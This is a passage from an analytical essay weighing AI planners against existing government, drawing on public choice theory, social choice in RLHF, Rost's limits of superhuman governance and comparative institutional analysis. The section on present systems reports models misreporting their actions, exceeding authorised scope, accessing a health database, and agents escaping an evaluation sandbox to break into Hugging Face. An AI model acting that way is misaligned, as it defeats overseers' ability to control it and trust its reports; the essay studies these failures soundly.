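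The risk is greater when the simulated citizens are language models. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that they are less averse to losses than people are and give less weight to the future. Suppose a bank pays £115 next year for £100 saved today. People who value next year's pound at 90p will save, because the £115 is worth £103.50 to them. Simulated citizens who value it at 70p will not, because the £115 is worth only £80.50 to them. A planner trained on these citizens would predict that a heavy tax on interest does no harm, because nobody was saving anyway.

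AI agents' approval of proposals in a simulation does not show that human voters would consent to an AI planner. Fortune (2026) described 15-day simulations of towns run by different language models. In the Claude town, 98% of votes on the agents' 58 proposals were in favour. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists several real attempts to create AI politicians, which attracted more media attention than votes. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, support for an "AI mayor" fell from one election to the next.

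An experiment closer to the brickworks town would put people under a language-model planner and pay some of them more when the planner chose a rule that hurt the rest. Those players could spend their own money on misleading evidence, or on persuading whoever writes the prompt. The planner could also promise a reward for investing and later decide whether to pay it. It could then fail in the ways that public choice theorists expect, which was not possible when the AI Economist and Democratic AI were tested on human players.

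## Does alignment make an AI planner benevolent?

In the AI Economist and Democratic AI experiments, researchers gave the planner both its motive and its objective. Advocates of AI planners expect alignment to supply both in a real government. But alignment can make a planner benevolent only if the planner's principals want to promote everyone's welfare and can define it.

### The case for yes

Most of the failings that public choice theorists found in rulers come from needs that an AI does not have. It does not need to win an election, enlarge a department, or earn income for itself or any heirs.

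An AI planner's designers could also choose its motive, which no constitution can do for a minister. A town can only guess from an official's record how much weight he puts on revenue. Designers could aim for a weight of zero, test the system in thousands of simulated towns, and then copy it for every town that wanted one, which is impossible with an honest mayor.

One of the main objections to rule by experts would also be somewhat weaker against an AI planner. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of people has the knowledge and virtue such rulers would need. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligent system might have the knowledge, so objectors would need a deeper argument. As for virtue, developers already train models on people's judgments about which answers are better, and a planner trained on judgments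 from everyone it would affect could perhaps learn to value everyone's welfare.

### Aligned with whom?

Even a planner with no interests of its own serves someone else's interests. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that describing AI systems as agents distracts from the organisations that build, buy and use them for their own purposes.

An example in Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) shows how a system can be aligned with its operator's goals (direct alignment) but not with society's (social alignment). Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep people using it, and the system makes politics more polarised. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed. If he sees the same polarisation and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and only social alignment has failed.

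In the brickworks town, a planner with perfect direct alignment could charge any of these taxes, depending on its principal.

| Principal | Tax per load | Town's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A council that counts every pound equally | £20 | £800,000 |
| A treasury that wants revenue | £30 | £750,000 |
| A mayor who needs the builders' votes and counts their pounds as £1.25 | £6.67 | £711,000 |
| A builders' association | £0 | £600,000 |
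| A neighbours' association that wants no smoke | £60 | £0 |

Better alignment techniques would not change any of these figures. The neighbours' planner closes the brickworks and leaves the town worse off than with no tax. The problem of self-interest that critics found in rulers now arises with the people who instruct the planner.

An AI planner that always obeys the minister replaces officials who might have refused an order or overcharged on their own account. Suppose one minister in five is self-interested and orders a £30 tax. An honest official refuses such an order half the time, and a dishonest one charges £30 whatever the minister wants. The town then gets the £30 tax 14.5% of the time if 5% of officials are dishonest, and 32.5% of the time if 25% are. The planner charges it 20% of the time, so it does better than the more corrupt department but worse than the mostly honest one,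 where some officials would have refused. Developers could train the planner to refuse too, but it would then follow their judgment about when to refuse, which would make them another principal.

Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and note that these could be different parties. They probably would be for a government planner, with a firm training it, an agency running it and a minister giving it instructions. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department over what Claude may do shows that such parties can want different things.

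Even a well-meaning principal has to decide whose welfare counts. Suppose each load of bricks also does £15 of damage in the next town. A planner aligned with the brickworks town would still charge £20 a load, but charging £35 to account for the damage in both towns would raise their combined welfare by £112,500.

Korinek and Balwit describe a benchmark, ideal social alignment, in which society has complete preferences and builds and controls the system itself. They accept that a perfectly altruistic operator could in theory achieve the same result. But if the altruist misjudges what people want, or people change their minds, "the supposed altruist would become a dictator". They consider this a serious risk where no democratic process can correct the operator.

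### Why the objective cannot come from a neutral rule

An altruist might try to avoid this by asking everyone and combining the answers. That is hard because majority preferences can form a cycle, as they did when the three residents voted on the brickworks. Two of them preferred no tax to a tax, two preferred a tax to a ban, and two preferred a ban to no tax.

Suppose the town wants a rule that treats all residents alike and all options alike, and that ranks any two options only by how residents rank those two. Every comparison above is two votes against one, so the rule has to settle all three in the same way. If it sides with the two, it produces the cycle. If it sides with the one, it produces the cycle in reverse. It could call every such comparison a tie, but then it fails for another set of residents:

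- A prefers a tax to no tax, and no tax to a ban.
- B prefers no tax to a tax, and a tax to a ban.
- C prefers a tax to a ban, and a ban to no tax.

Two of the three residents prefer a tax to no tax, and two prefer no tax to a ban, so the options in each pair tie. A consistent ranking must then tie the tax with the ban, although all three residents prefer the tax. Arrow's theorem also covers rules that favour some residents or options.

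In practice, designers drop the condition that the ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Many rules then become possible, and they give different results. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters, and the table adds the town's options to it.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
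|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No tax | Tax | Ban |
| 4 | No tax | Ban | Tax |
| 9 | Tax | Ban | No tax |
| 4 | Ban | No tax | Tax |
| 2 | Ban | Tax | No tax |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. The ban wins with 25 points, against 24 for the tax and 20 for no tax. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is the ban, and no tax then beats the tax by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a cycle, and ranked pairs ignores the narrowest one, the 12 to 11 for no tax over the tax, so the tax wins. Three respectable rules therefore produce three different policies from the same opinions, and the town's welfare could be £0, £600,000 or £800,000 depending on the rule.

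### What training on human judgments does

Developers of language models apply a rule of this kind, often without choosing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers and say which is better. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the chance of someone preferring answer y to answer z is

1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))).

An answer that scores one point more than another should therefore win about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

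This method treats disagreement as noise around a correct answer that everyone shares. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show what happens when people really disagree. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, the method ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen rival, which is the Borda count. For the 23 residents, the ban wins 54.3% of its comparisons, the tax 52.2% and no tax 43.5%, so a planner trained this way would ban bricks. Many developers first replace each set of votes with the majority's choice. Here that produces a three-way tie, because each option beats one rival and loses to the other.

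The result can also depend on how many versions of an option the data contain. Suppose the developer adds a second ban with slightly different wording, and residents choose between the two bans at random. The tax now wins 53.6% of its comparisons and each ban wins 52.9%, so the planner taxes bricks even though no resident's preferences have changed. This is a practical problem because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to large groups of similar answers, but designers have to decide what counts as similar.

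Real reward models score all answers with one formula, so they cannot adjust one answer's score without changing others. For formulas that add up fixed features of an answer, Luise Ge, Halpern and others proved that a model can score one answer above another that every person prefers. The proof does not establish how often this happens, but no standard voting rule would ever rank the answers this way.

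Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose 60 of 100 residents vote to scrap the tax. If they gain £1 each and the other 40 lose £100 each, the net loss is £3,940. If they gain £100 each and the others lose £1 each, the net gain is £5,960, but the votes are the same. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, asking each person for two comparisons reveals enough to pursue any social welfare function. The designers still have to choose the function. If one policy gives everyone 2 units of well-being and another gives half the people 3 and the rest 1, a function that adds up well-being ranks the two policies equally, while one that multiplies it ranks the equal policy higher.

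A planner could avoid picking a winner by choosing at random. A maximal lottery sets the odds so that no other option or lottery has a majority over it on average. For the 23 residents, it gives the tax a 7 in 11 chance, no tax 3 in 11 and the ban 1 in 11. A lottery suits a chatbot that answers the same question millions of times, since its answers can reflect the range of opinion. It suits a tax less well, because a single draw commits the town to one policy and a yearly draw would leave brickworks unable to plan.

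Chatbot developers can also avoid the problem by giving each group of users its own version. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a party of friends who split up to eat at different restaurants, but note that a national government could not do this if it needed one system for all its citizens. The town has the same problem with its bricks, because everyone breathes the same air.

People who know how a planner learns can also sway it with false answers. Conitzer and colleagues imagine two people who rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third who thinks it deserves 3. The average is 5, but the third person can lower it to 4 by claiming a rating of 0. Using the middle rating prevents this, because it stays at 6 either way. But the middle rating works only when opinions lie on a single scale, and it ignores how strongly anyone feels. With £1,000,000 a year at stake, the builders would have good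 reason to study the rule.

Some developers train models on a written list of principles instead, which they call a constitution. This makes the objective easier to inspect, but somebody has to choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict. Conitzer and colleagues quote the method's inventors as saying they chose their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research.

### Buchanan's objection that there is nothing to find

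All these methods assume that a social preference exists and that the difficulty is measuring it. Buchanan denied that one exists. In "Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets" (1954), he replied to Arrow that we can ask for consistent preferences from a person but not from a society, because a society is not a person. He saw some merit in voting cycles, because a majority that can lose the next vote cannot impose its choice permanently.

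In his Nobel lecture, Buchanan compared politics with trade. Nobody goes to market to bring about a particular result for the whole society, according to a passage in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 2233* (2017). Buchanan thought that politics was likewise a way for people to get what they separately want. He rejected the idea that people in politics search for ideals "defined independently of the values of the participants" (quoted in Hayek Order's *Niranjan Rajadhyaksha quotes*, 2009).

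If he was right, better training cannot bring a planner closer to the true objective, because there isn't one. An AI could still be useful in the role Buchanan gave economists in a 1959 paper. According to Students For Liberty (2024), he wanted them to present a policy as a hypothesis that everyone could gain from it once the winners had compensated the losers. People test the hypothesis by agreeing or refusing. An AI could search millions of combinations of taxes and payments for ones like the package that left the builders and the neighbours £100,000 better off each. It would act as an adviser, and the town would vote on the packages it found.

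On this view, predicting that people would agree does not replace their actual agreement. In one proposal by Conitzer and colleagues, a system would predict how a representative sample of people would rate many possible answers, hold a simulated vote and return the winner. This might improve a chatbot's answers, but a neighbour who would have refused the package still never gets the chance to do so, even if the prediction is right about nearly everyone else.

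The weakness in Buchanan's position is that the brickworks keeps smoking while people fail to agree, even though the neighbours never consented to the smoke. As a compromise, Korinek and Balwit propose that an AI system should follow only the preferences that a society agrees or nearly agrees on, such as saving lives, and leave the rest to individual freedom or politics.

This gives the planner very little to do, because the 23 residents don't unanimously prefer any option to another. If the planner acts on majorities of at least 60%, it learns only that a ban is better than no tax. At 55%, it also learns that a tax is better than a ban, which is enough to choose the tax. At 52%, it also learns that no tax is better than a tax, so its instructions contradict one another. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides whether the planner acts.

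### How well present systems keep to their instructions

So far this section has assumed that the planner does exactly what its principals intend. The best-known AI systems do not yet do this reliably. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

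NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up on hard tasks, but showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. It also tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the change.

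A planner would face the same trade-off. Suppose the council authorises it only to set the brick tax, and it lacks good figures on smoke damage. A planner that gives up easily would leave the tax at a poor guess, while one that persists might get into the hospital's records to count patients with bad lungs. The second planner would have broken the law while pursuing exactly what the council wanted. Rai mentions that an experimental OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health system database.

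In a separate incident, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. A different agent later got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions during a training run. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. Public choice theorists expect harm from people who want money or power, but pursuing a high score was enough to lead these agents to do harm.

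The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra do not include how often the model misbehaved, so nobody can use them to estimate the risk from a planner. They also rest largely on OpenAI's own account. The decision shows that a developer's tests can find such faults before release, and that OpenAI was willing to postpone a product because of them. It also shows that a more capable model is not always better aligned. Even a town that was happy with its planner would therefore have to test each new version, and it could not rely on the planner's own reports, since inaccurate reporting was one of the faults.

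### A ruler much abler than the people it rules

Suppose that developers solve these problems and the planner tries to carry out its mandate. Rost argues that political theory still assumes "cognitive comparability", his term for a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. He imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with authority over a limited area such as monitoring treaties. Human institutions can override it and must renew its mandate periodically. He tests this arrangement against six conditions for acceptable government and finds that it fails four of them for reasons that better alignment would not remove.

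An AI planner would lack legitimacy because citizens should be able to judge the reasons for the laws that bind them, and they could not judge the planner's. Rost separates reasoning that people cannot yet see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even if it were fully written out. Only the second kind is a permanent obstacle, and he expects it in a system valued for thinking in ways that people cannot.

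The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree when someone has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not that person uses it. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. On this view, a benevolent AI planner that nobody could effectively challenge would dominate people just as a selfish one would, even if it never harmed anyone. This argument will not persuade readers who care only about results, but the public choice critics shared some of Pettit's concern, since they wanted rules that did not depend on a ruler's goodwill.

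The other two failures concern the limits of the system's power and what happens if it breaks down. Each success gives legislatures a reason to give it another task, and in a crisis people may welcome its help outside its mandate. If it fails, there may be no other institution able to take over. Rost thinks better institutions might solve these two problems, such as independent courts that enforce the mandate or several AI systems that check one another. He thinks the two remaining conditions, accountability and the ability to correct the system, depend on technical progress.

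Rost's most useful point is that safeguards could all fail at once, even if they normally back each other up. Legislators can see whether a central bank met its inflation target, question its governors and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Suppose each of three checks misses one bad decision in five. If they fail independently, one in 125 escapes all three. But if all three depend on overseers understanding an AI system too complex for them, they miss the same decisions, and one in five gets through.

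Defenders of an AI planner can answer that good results are enough to justify it, which Rost calls the strongest case for AI government. But people need an independent way to judge the results, and a system far more capable than they are could influence the measures they use. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those measures still reflected what people valued.

Rost considers the objection that he built in his conclusion by applying standards designed for humans to something he defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission. This answers the charge that the standards are too strict in general, but not the charge that no superhuman system could meet them. If legitimacy requires that citizens follow the system's reasoning, and that reasoning is by definition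 beyond them, the system fails by definition. The argument about checks failing together is less open to this objection, because it depends on how the overseers get their information.

It also applies to less capable planners, to differing degrees. Rost suggests limiting an AI system's authority to areas where people can judge it by its results. The brick tax might qualify, since the council could put up its own air monitors and hire someone to check the damage estimate. If the same planner set every tax in the country, the government would need its own model of the whole economy to check its work.

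## Comparing the planner with the alternatives that exist

A planner that fails some of these checks may still be the best choice, because every other arrangement fails some of them too. The last check is therefore to compare the likely results of the arrangements a society could actually have. Economists call this comparative institutional analysis. Its best-known statement came from a dispute over who should pay for invention.

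### Demsetz against Arrow

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow, who also proved the theorem about social rankings, gave three reasons why private firms pay for too little research. Research is risky, and inventors who could insure against failure would try less hard to succeed. Others can copy much of what an inventor discovers. And because sharing a discovery costs almost nothing, society does best if everyone can use it free, which leaves the inventor with no income from it. Selling a discovery is also awkward. Someone who has invented a smokeless kiln cannot show a brickworks what the idea is worth without revealing it.

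Arrow concluded that invention would get the right share of resources only if government, or another body that does not depend on profit, paid for it. Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, objected that nobody can establish this by studying only the market. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares the mistake to that of a skating judge who awards the prize to the second of two contestants after watching only the first.

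Demsetz called this way of thinking the nirvana approach, and later economists renamed it the nirvana fallacy. People who commit it conclude that a real institution is inefficient because it falls short of an ideal. Demsetz still let economists use the ideal as a yardstick, provided that they measure every practical alternative against it (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021).

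He thought the nirvana approach made three further errors more likely. One is to assume that an untried institution will do what the existing one cannot.

Another mistake is to expect a free lunch by ignoring what a remedy costs. Suppose insurance against a failed kiln would be worth £10,000 to an inventor but would cost £15,000 to sell and police. Nobody offers it, and society loses nothing by going without. Demsetz made the same point about iron ore, which miners sensibly leave in the ground when it costs too much to dig up.

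The last error is to assume that people could be different. Arrow counted people's dislike of risk and the carelessness of insured people as reasons markets fall short. Demsetz answered that officials dislike risk too. He wrote that politicians held back from improving the postal service because layoffs might lose them votes.

Arrow was more careful than this suggests. He wrote that firms underinvest "as compared with an ideal", and he pointed out that universities, governments and private individuals already did most basic research, so the alternative he had in mind existed. He also wanted someone to examine the motives behind government decisions, and cited an argument that officials avoid risky inventions and centralise too much. But these doubts came after his conclusion and did not change it, as Demsetz complained. Settling the matter would require comparing what public and private research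 money has achieved. Arrow knew of one encouraging attempt, a 1958 study of hybrid corn.

Critics of government can commit the same fallacy. The Fraser Institute's chapter treats American rice subsidies as evidence that the government sector is inefficient. By Demsetz's standard, that conclusion requires showing that a feasible political system would drop the subsidies without doing something worse.

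### Is a better arrangement feasible?

The American economist Oliver Williamson proposed a test for such claims. In his 2009 Nobel lecture, he presumes an existing arrangement to be efficient if nobody can describe a better, feasible one that people could introduce at a net gain. He wanted the test to apply equally to public and private institutions. Policy analysts had counted the costs of making and enforcing agreements in markets but had assumed that government had none. Williamson quoted the economist Avinash Dixit's caricature of policy made by an "omnipotent, omniscient, and benevolent dictator". In his terms, such a dictator faces no obstacles to carrying out a policy, is free of the limits of human reasoning, and does not act opportunistically.

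Fabella (2016) uses "proto-failure" for a market flaw that an ideal government could correct, and counts it as a market failure only if the actual government would improve matters. The brickworks smoke is a market failure under the treasury that wants only revenue, because its tax is still better for the town than none, but it is only a proto-failure under the honest treasury that misjudges the damage and leaves the town worse off than before. McGinnis and Stippich (2024) apply the same reasoning to American competition law and conclude that a flawed market may be better than the available remedies.

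Williamson's lecture also answers the appealing argument that the town could never lose from an AI planner that overrode the existing government only where it could do better. Williamson considered the same argument about firms. If a large firm could buy its supplier, leave it alone, and intervene only when that brought a gain, every merger would be harmless and one firm might as well run the whole economy. The argument fails because nothing enforces the firm's promise to intervene only for a gain. The new owner controls the accounts, so it can claim gains that never happened, and the supplier's managers take less care of the machines because they no longer own them. In the town, the planner or its operators would produce the figures showing that each intervention had helped, and officials who expected to be overruled would have less reason to do their work well.

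The test has its own weakness, because powerful people can make a reform infeasible. If the builders can block any tax on bricks, nobody can introduce a better arrangement, and the smoky town is presumed efficient under Williamson's test. Anyone using the test should therefore ask why an alternative is infeasible, since a lobby's influence, unlike a law of physics, may not last.

### Disorder and dictatorship

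In *The New Comparative Economics*, Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003) offer a way to choose between feasible arrangements. They argue that capitalist institutions reflect a trade-off between disorder and dictatorship. Disorder is the harm that private people do to one another, by theft, fraud or pollution. Dictatorship is the harm that the state and its officials do, by confiscation or bribery. Giving the state more power usually reduces disorder but makes abuse of that power more harmful.

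With invented figures, the brickworks town might face these yearly costs, in thousands of pounds.

| Arrangement | Disorder | Abuse of power | Total | Total if abuse costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Neighbours can sue | 110 | 30 | 140 | 170 |
| A regulator sets limits | 50 | 70 | 120 | 190 |
| The council owns the works | 20 | 220 | 240 | 460 |

A regulator is the best choice for this town, but a town with more abusive officials does better with lawsuits. An institution that works well in one country may therefore fail in another. Djankov and colleagues use this trade-off to study what happened when colonial powers took their institutions abroad.

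Suppose an AI planner cut the cost of disorder to 10. It would beat the regulator in the first town if the expected abuse, by the planner or by the people controlling it, cost less than 110. In the second town it would only have to beat the lawsuits, so it would do better if the expected abuse cost less than 160. The worse-governed town has more to gain from an AI planner, but its abusive officials would probably write the planner's instructions.

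### An AI planner against the government we have

Suppose the existing government produces 60 units of welfare. An AI planner would produce 90 if its objective were right and −200 if it were wrong. If p is the chance that the objective is wrong, the planner is the better choice when

90(1 − p) − 200p > 60,

which is when p is below 30/290, or about 10%. The objective could be wrong because training failed, because a selfish principal chose it, or because a well-meaning principal left out the next town.

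If people can override the planner in time to limit the loss to 20, the condition becomes 90(1 − p) − 20p > 60, and the planner is the better choice when p is below 30/110, or about 27%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the quality of the override and of the alternative.

| Situation | Planner is better if the chance of a wrong objective is below |
|---|---|
| No override | 10.3% |
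| Override always limits the loss to 20 | 27.3% |
| Override works half the time | 15.0% |
| Override always works, but people also use it on one good planner in five | 23.1% |
| Override always works, and the existing government could reach 70 by taking AI advice | 18.2% |

In the fourth row, people who wrongly stop a good planner go back to the existing government and its 60. The last row matters because an AI adviser is also feasible and might beat both the AI planner and the unaided government.

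The override matters more as the worst outcome gets worse. If a wrong objective would cause a loss of 2,000, a town without an override should accept the planner only if p is below 1.4%. An override that works half the time raises this threshold only to 2.7%, while one that always limits the loss to 20 keeps it at 27.3%. When the stakes are high, the town should therefore spend more effort testing the override than refining its estimate of the planner's benefits.

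The nirvana fallacy can distort this comparison in either direction. A supporter of AI planners commits it by setting p at zero and comparing 90 with 60. Demsetz's warning about imagining different people still applies to everyone who writes the AI's objective or operates its override, even if designers can choose the machine's motives.

An opponent of the planner commits the fallacy by comparing it with democracy at its best. The existing government's 60 may be an average, with good governments producing 80 four times in five and bad ones producing −20 the rest of the time. Comparing the planner only with the good governments lowers the threshold from 27% to 9%. Comparing it with an imaginary democracy that always produces 100 would rule out even a perfect AI planner.

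### Removing bad rulers

In 2024 the economist Pierre Lemieux asked on the blog EconLog why we should not replace the state with an AI robot. He could easily imagine the robot controlling its budget better than governments do. Citizens could control it only by training it beforehand or unplugging it afterwards, but he thought the typical citizen has no influence over the state now either. He thought an AI government could hardly copy democracy's chance of "throwing out the rascals" when they harm a large majority. Lemieux also doubted that AI posed much danger, and cited a claim that it was less intelligent than a cat. That has aged badly, but his argument about rulers doesn't depend on it.

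An election has advantages over an off switch. It takes place on a fixed date, so nobody has to prove a fault first. With an off switch, someone has to decide when to use it, and the people who profit from the planner will try to influence that person. An election also supplies a replacement, whereas a country that switches off its planner may have no officials left who remember how to do the job. But as Lemieux's phrase "a large majority" shows, elections give much less protection to a minority that the rest are content to harm.

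Goldstein and Salib make a fuller case, based on democracies' ability to correct their errors. Voters can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. The losers accept the result because they expect to win later, so no policy is final. Democracies can also change their own institutions, through legislation, constitutional amendments and new voting systems.

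They add that elections give a selfish leader a reason to provide public goods. Suppose a leader can spend £1 million either on cash for supporters or on a sewer worth £500 to each of the town's residents. A leader who needs 10 supporters to stay in power can give them £100,000 each, so the supporters prefer the cash. A leader who needs 5,000 can give them only £200 each, so the supporters prefer the sewer. An AI planner that needs no supporters has no such incentive to choose either one, so whether it builds the sewer depends entirely on its objective.

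Goldstein and Salib compare institutions by their expected value. In their example, a small group with good morals could seize power and steer society towards a future with half of all physically possible value, but it has only a 20% chance of succeeding. A society that keeps markets and democracy is certain to reach 45%. The seizure of power is worth 10% on average, so the liberal society is the better choice, and would be even if it reached only 15%.

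The example assumes that the liberal society cannot fail. If it might, the 45% future is still worth choosing as long as its chance of success is above about 22%. Someone could therefore be quite pessimistic about democracy and still choose it, although real estimates of either number would be little more than guesses.

### Whether existing institutions can keep up

The main reply is that elections and laws may correct mistakes too slowly. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before passing it. Some of the Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply until August 2028.

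Suppose a bad policy does 10 units of harm in its first year. The table compares three ways of correcting it, first when the yearly harm stays the same and then when it doubles every year.

| When someone corrects the mistake | Total harm if it stays constant | Total harm if it doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| After one year, by a review | 10 | 10 |
| After four years, by an election | 40 | 150 |
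| After eight years, when the ruler leaves | 80 | 2,550 |

Goldstein and Salib argue that error correction will be more valuable in the far future, because policies will be more uncertain and long-lived dictators could entrench bad ones. The table supports their argument, since having an election rather than none prevents 40 units of harm when harm is constant and 2,400 when it doubles. But it also supports their critics, because the harm done before the election rises from 40 to 150, so elections alone are less adequate when change is faster.

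A deeper worry is that the institutions may not survive. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which AI and robots can replace most human work. He thinks democratic institutions rest partly on the dependence that has always existed between owners of capital and ordinary people. Without it, elites would have a reason to undo public education and no reason to pay for a basic income. He also expects the largest AI companies to become part of the security state, able to punish a country by cutting off its access to AI. He asks who would control the people controlling the AI, and public choice critics ask the same about a planner.

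Goldstein and Salib reply that voters who are losing their incomes will demand redistribution. Oil states can ignore their citizens because the state owns the oil and needs few people to sell it. Goldstein and Salib argue that where private citizens own the AI systems, the government still depends on people to pay taxes. Even if one company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to tax or expropriate it. Such a vote works only if the government can enforce it, which Carvalho doubts. They disagree mostly about whether AI companies become indispensable to the army and the economy before governments learn to restrain them.

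Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions will need updating, "perhaps radically". For instance, if AI systems could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters. They suggest remedies such as capping the AI systems' share of the vote. Nobody has tried these reforms, so a reformed democracy, like the planner, is partly untested. A fair comparison would account for the chance that the reforms fail as well as the chance that the planner's objective is wrong.

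### Five ways to govern AI in late 2026

The same method applies to choices that governments and companies already face. None of the five arrangements below puts an AI planner in charge, but a town that bought such a planner would rely on these arrangements to find its faults.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What they want | What they know | How people can undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policy | The company's leaders | Revenue, a lead over rivals, a good reputation | More than anyone about their own models | The company can act at once, but outsiders cannot make it |
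| White House accord | The companies that signed | The same, and the president's goodwill | What their own controls and an auditor report | Public pressure, since no court can enforce it |
| Illinois's audit law | Legislators impose the duty and auditors judge | Auditors want more work, legislators want votes | What companies have to show the auditor | Legislators can amend it and courts can review it |
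| EU enforcement | The European Commission | Safety, authority, good relations with industry and other governments | What it can compel companies to disclose | Companies can appeal to the EU's courts |
| Outside evaluators | Nobody, as they only report | Access, funding, a reputation for accuracy | What they can test in the time allowed | Other evaluators can repeat the tests |

Company policies are the fastest to take effect. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for a regulator, and gave up revenue to do it. But companies can weaken a policy just as quickly. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing its development. The company had earlier pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that pledge for cases where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. An economist would expect this, since a company that pauses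 alone bears all the losses while its rivals carry on.

The White House accord could in principle solve that problem by getting rivals to move together. Six companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Because it is voluntary, a company that expects its rivals to break it has the same reason to break it first.

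Illinois's law makes audits a legal duty, so a company cannot drop them when they become inconvenient. How much the audits reveal will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, because an auditor who can lose a client by reporting a fault has a reason to overlook it. Congress could also override the state law.

The EU has the strongest formal powers of the five. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the EU is slow and subject to pressure from governments and industry. In July 2026 an amending law delayed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay may have corrected an unrealistic timetable, or it may have rewarded lobbying.

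Outside evaluators can't stop anything themselves, but they can inform people who can. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave the public an account that did not come only from OpenAI, although it appeared more than a month after the attack. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Either company can withdraw that access, which gives evaluators some reason to be tactful.

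These arrangements can also work together. Suppose a company finds 90% of the serious faults in its models but acts on only half of those when a release is worth a lot of money, so it stops 45% of the faults. A regulator that finds only half of the faults but acts on 90% of those also stops 45%. If evaluators with the company's level of access reported to the regulator, together they would stop 81%.

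That combination could be another imaginary ideal, so it has to pass Williamson's test as well. The EU's law comes close to allowing it, because the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It is uncertain whether the experts would see as much as the company's own staff, and whether the Commission would act on their findings if the company was important to Europe's economy.
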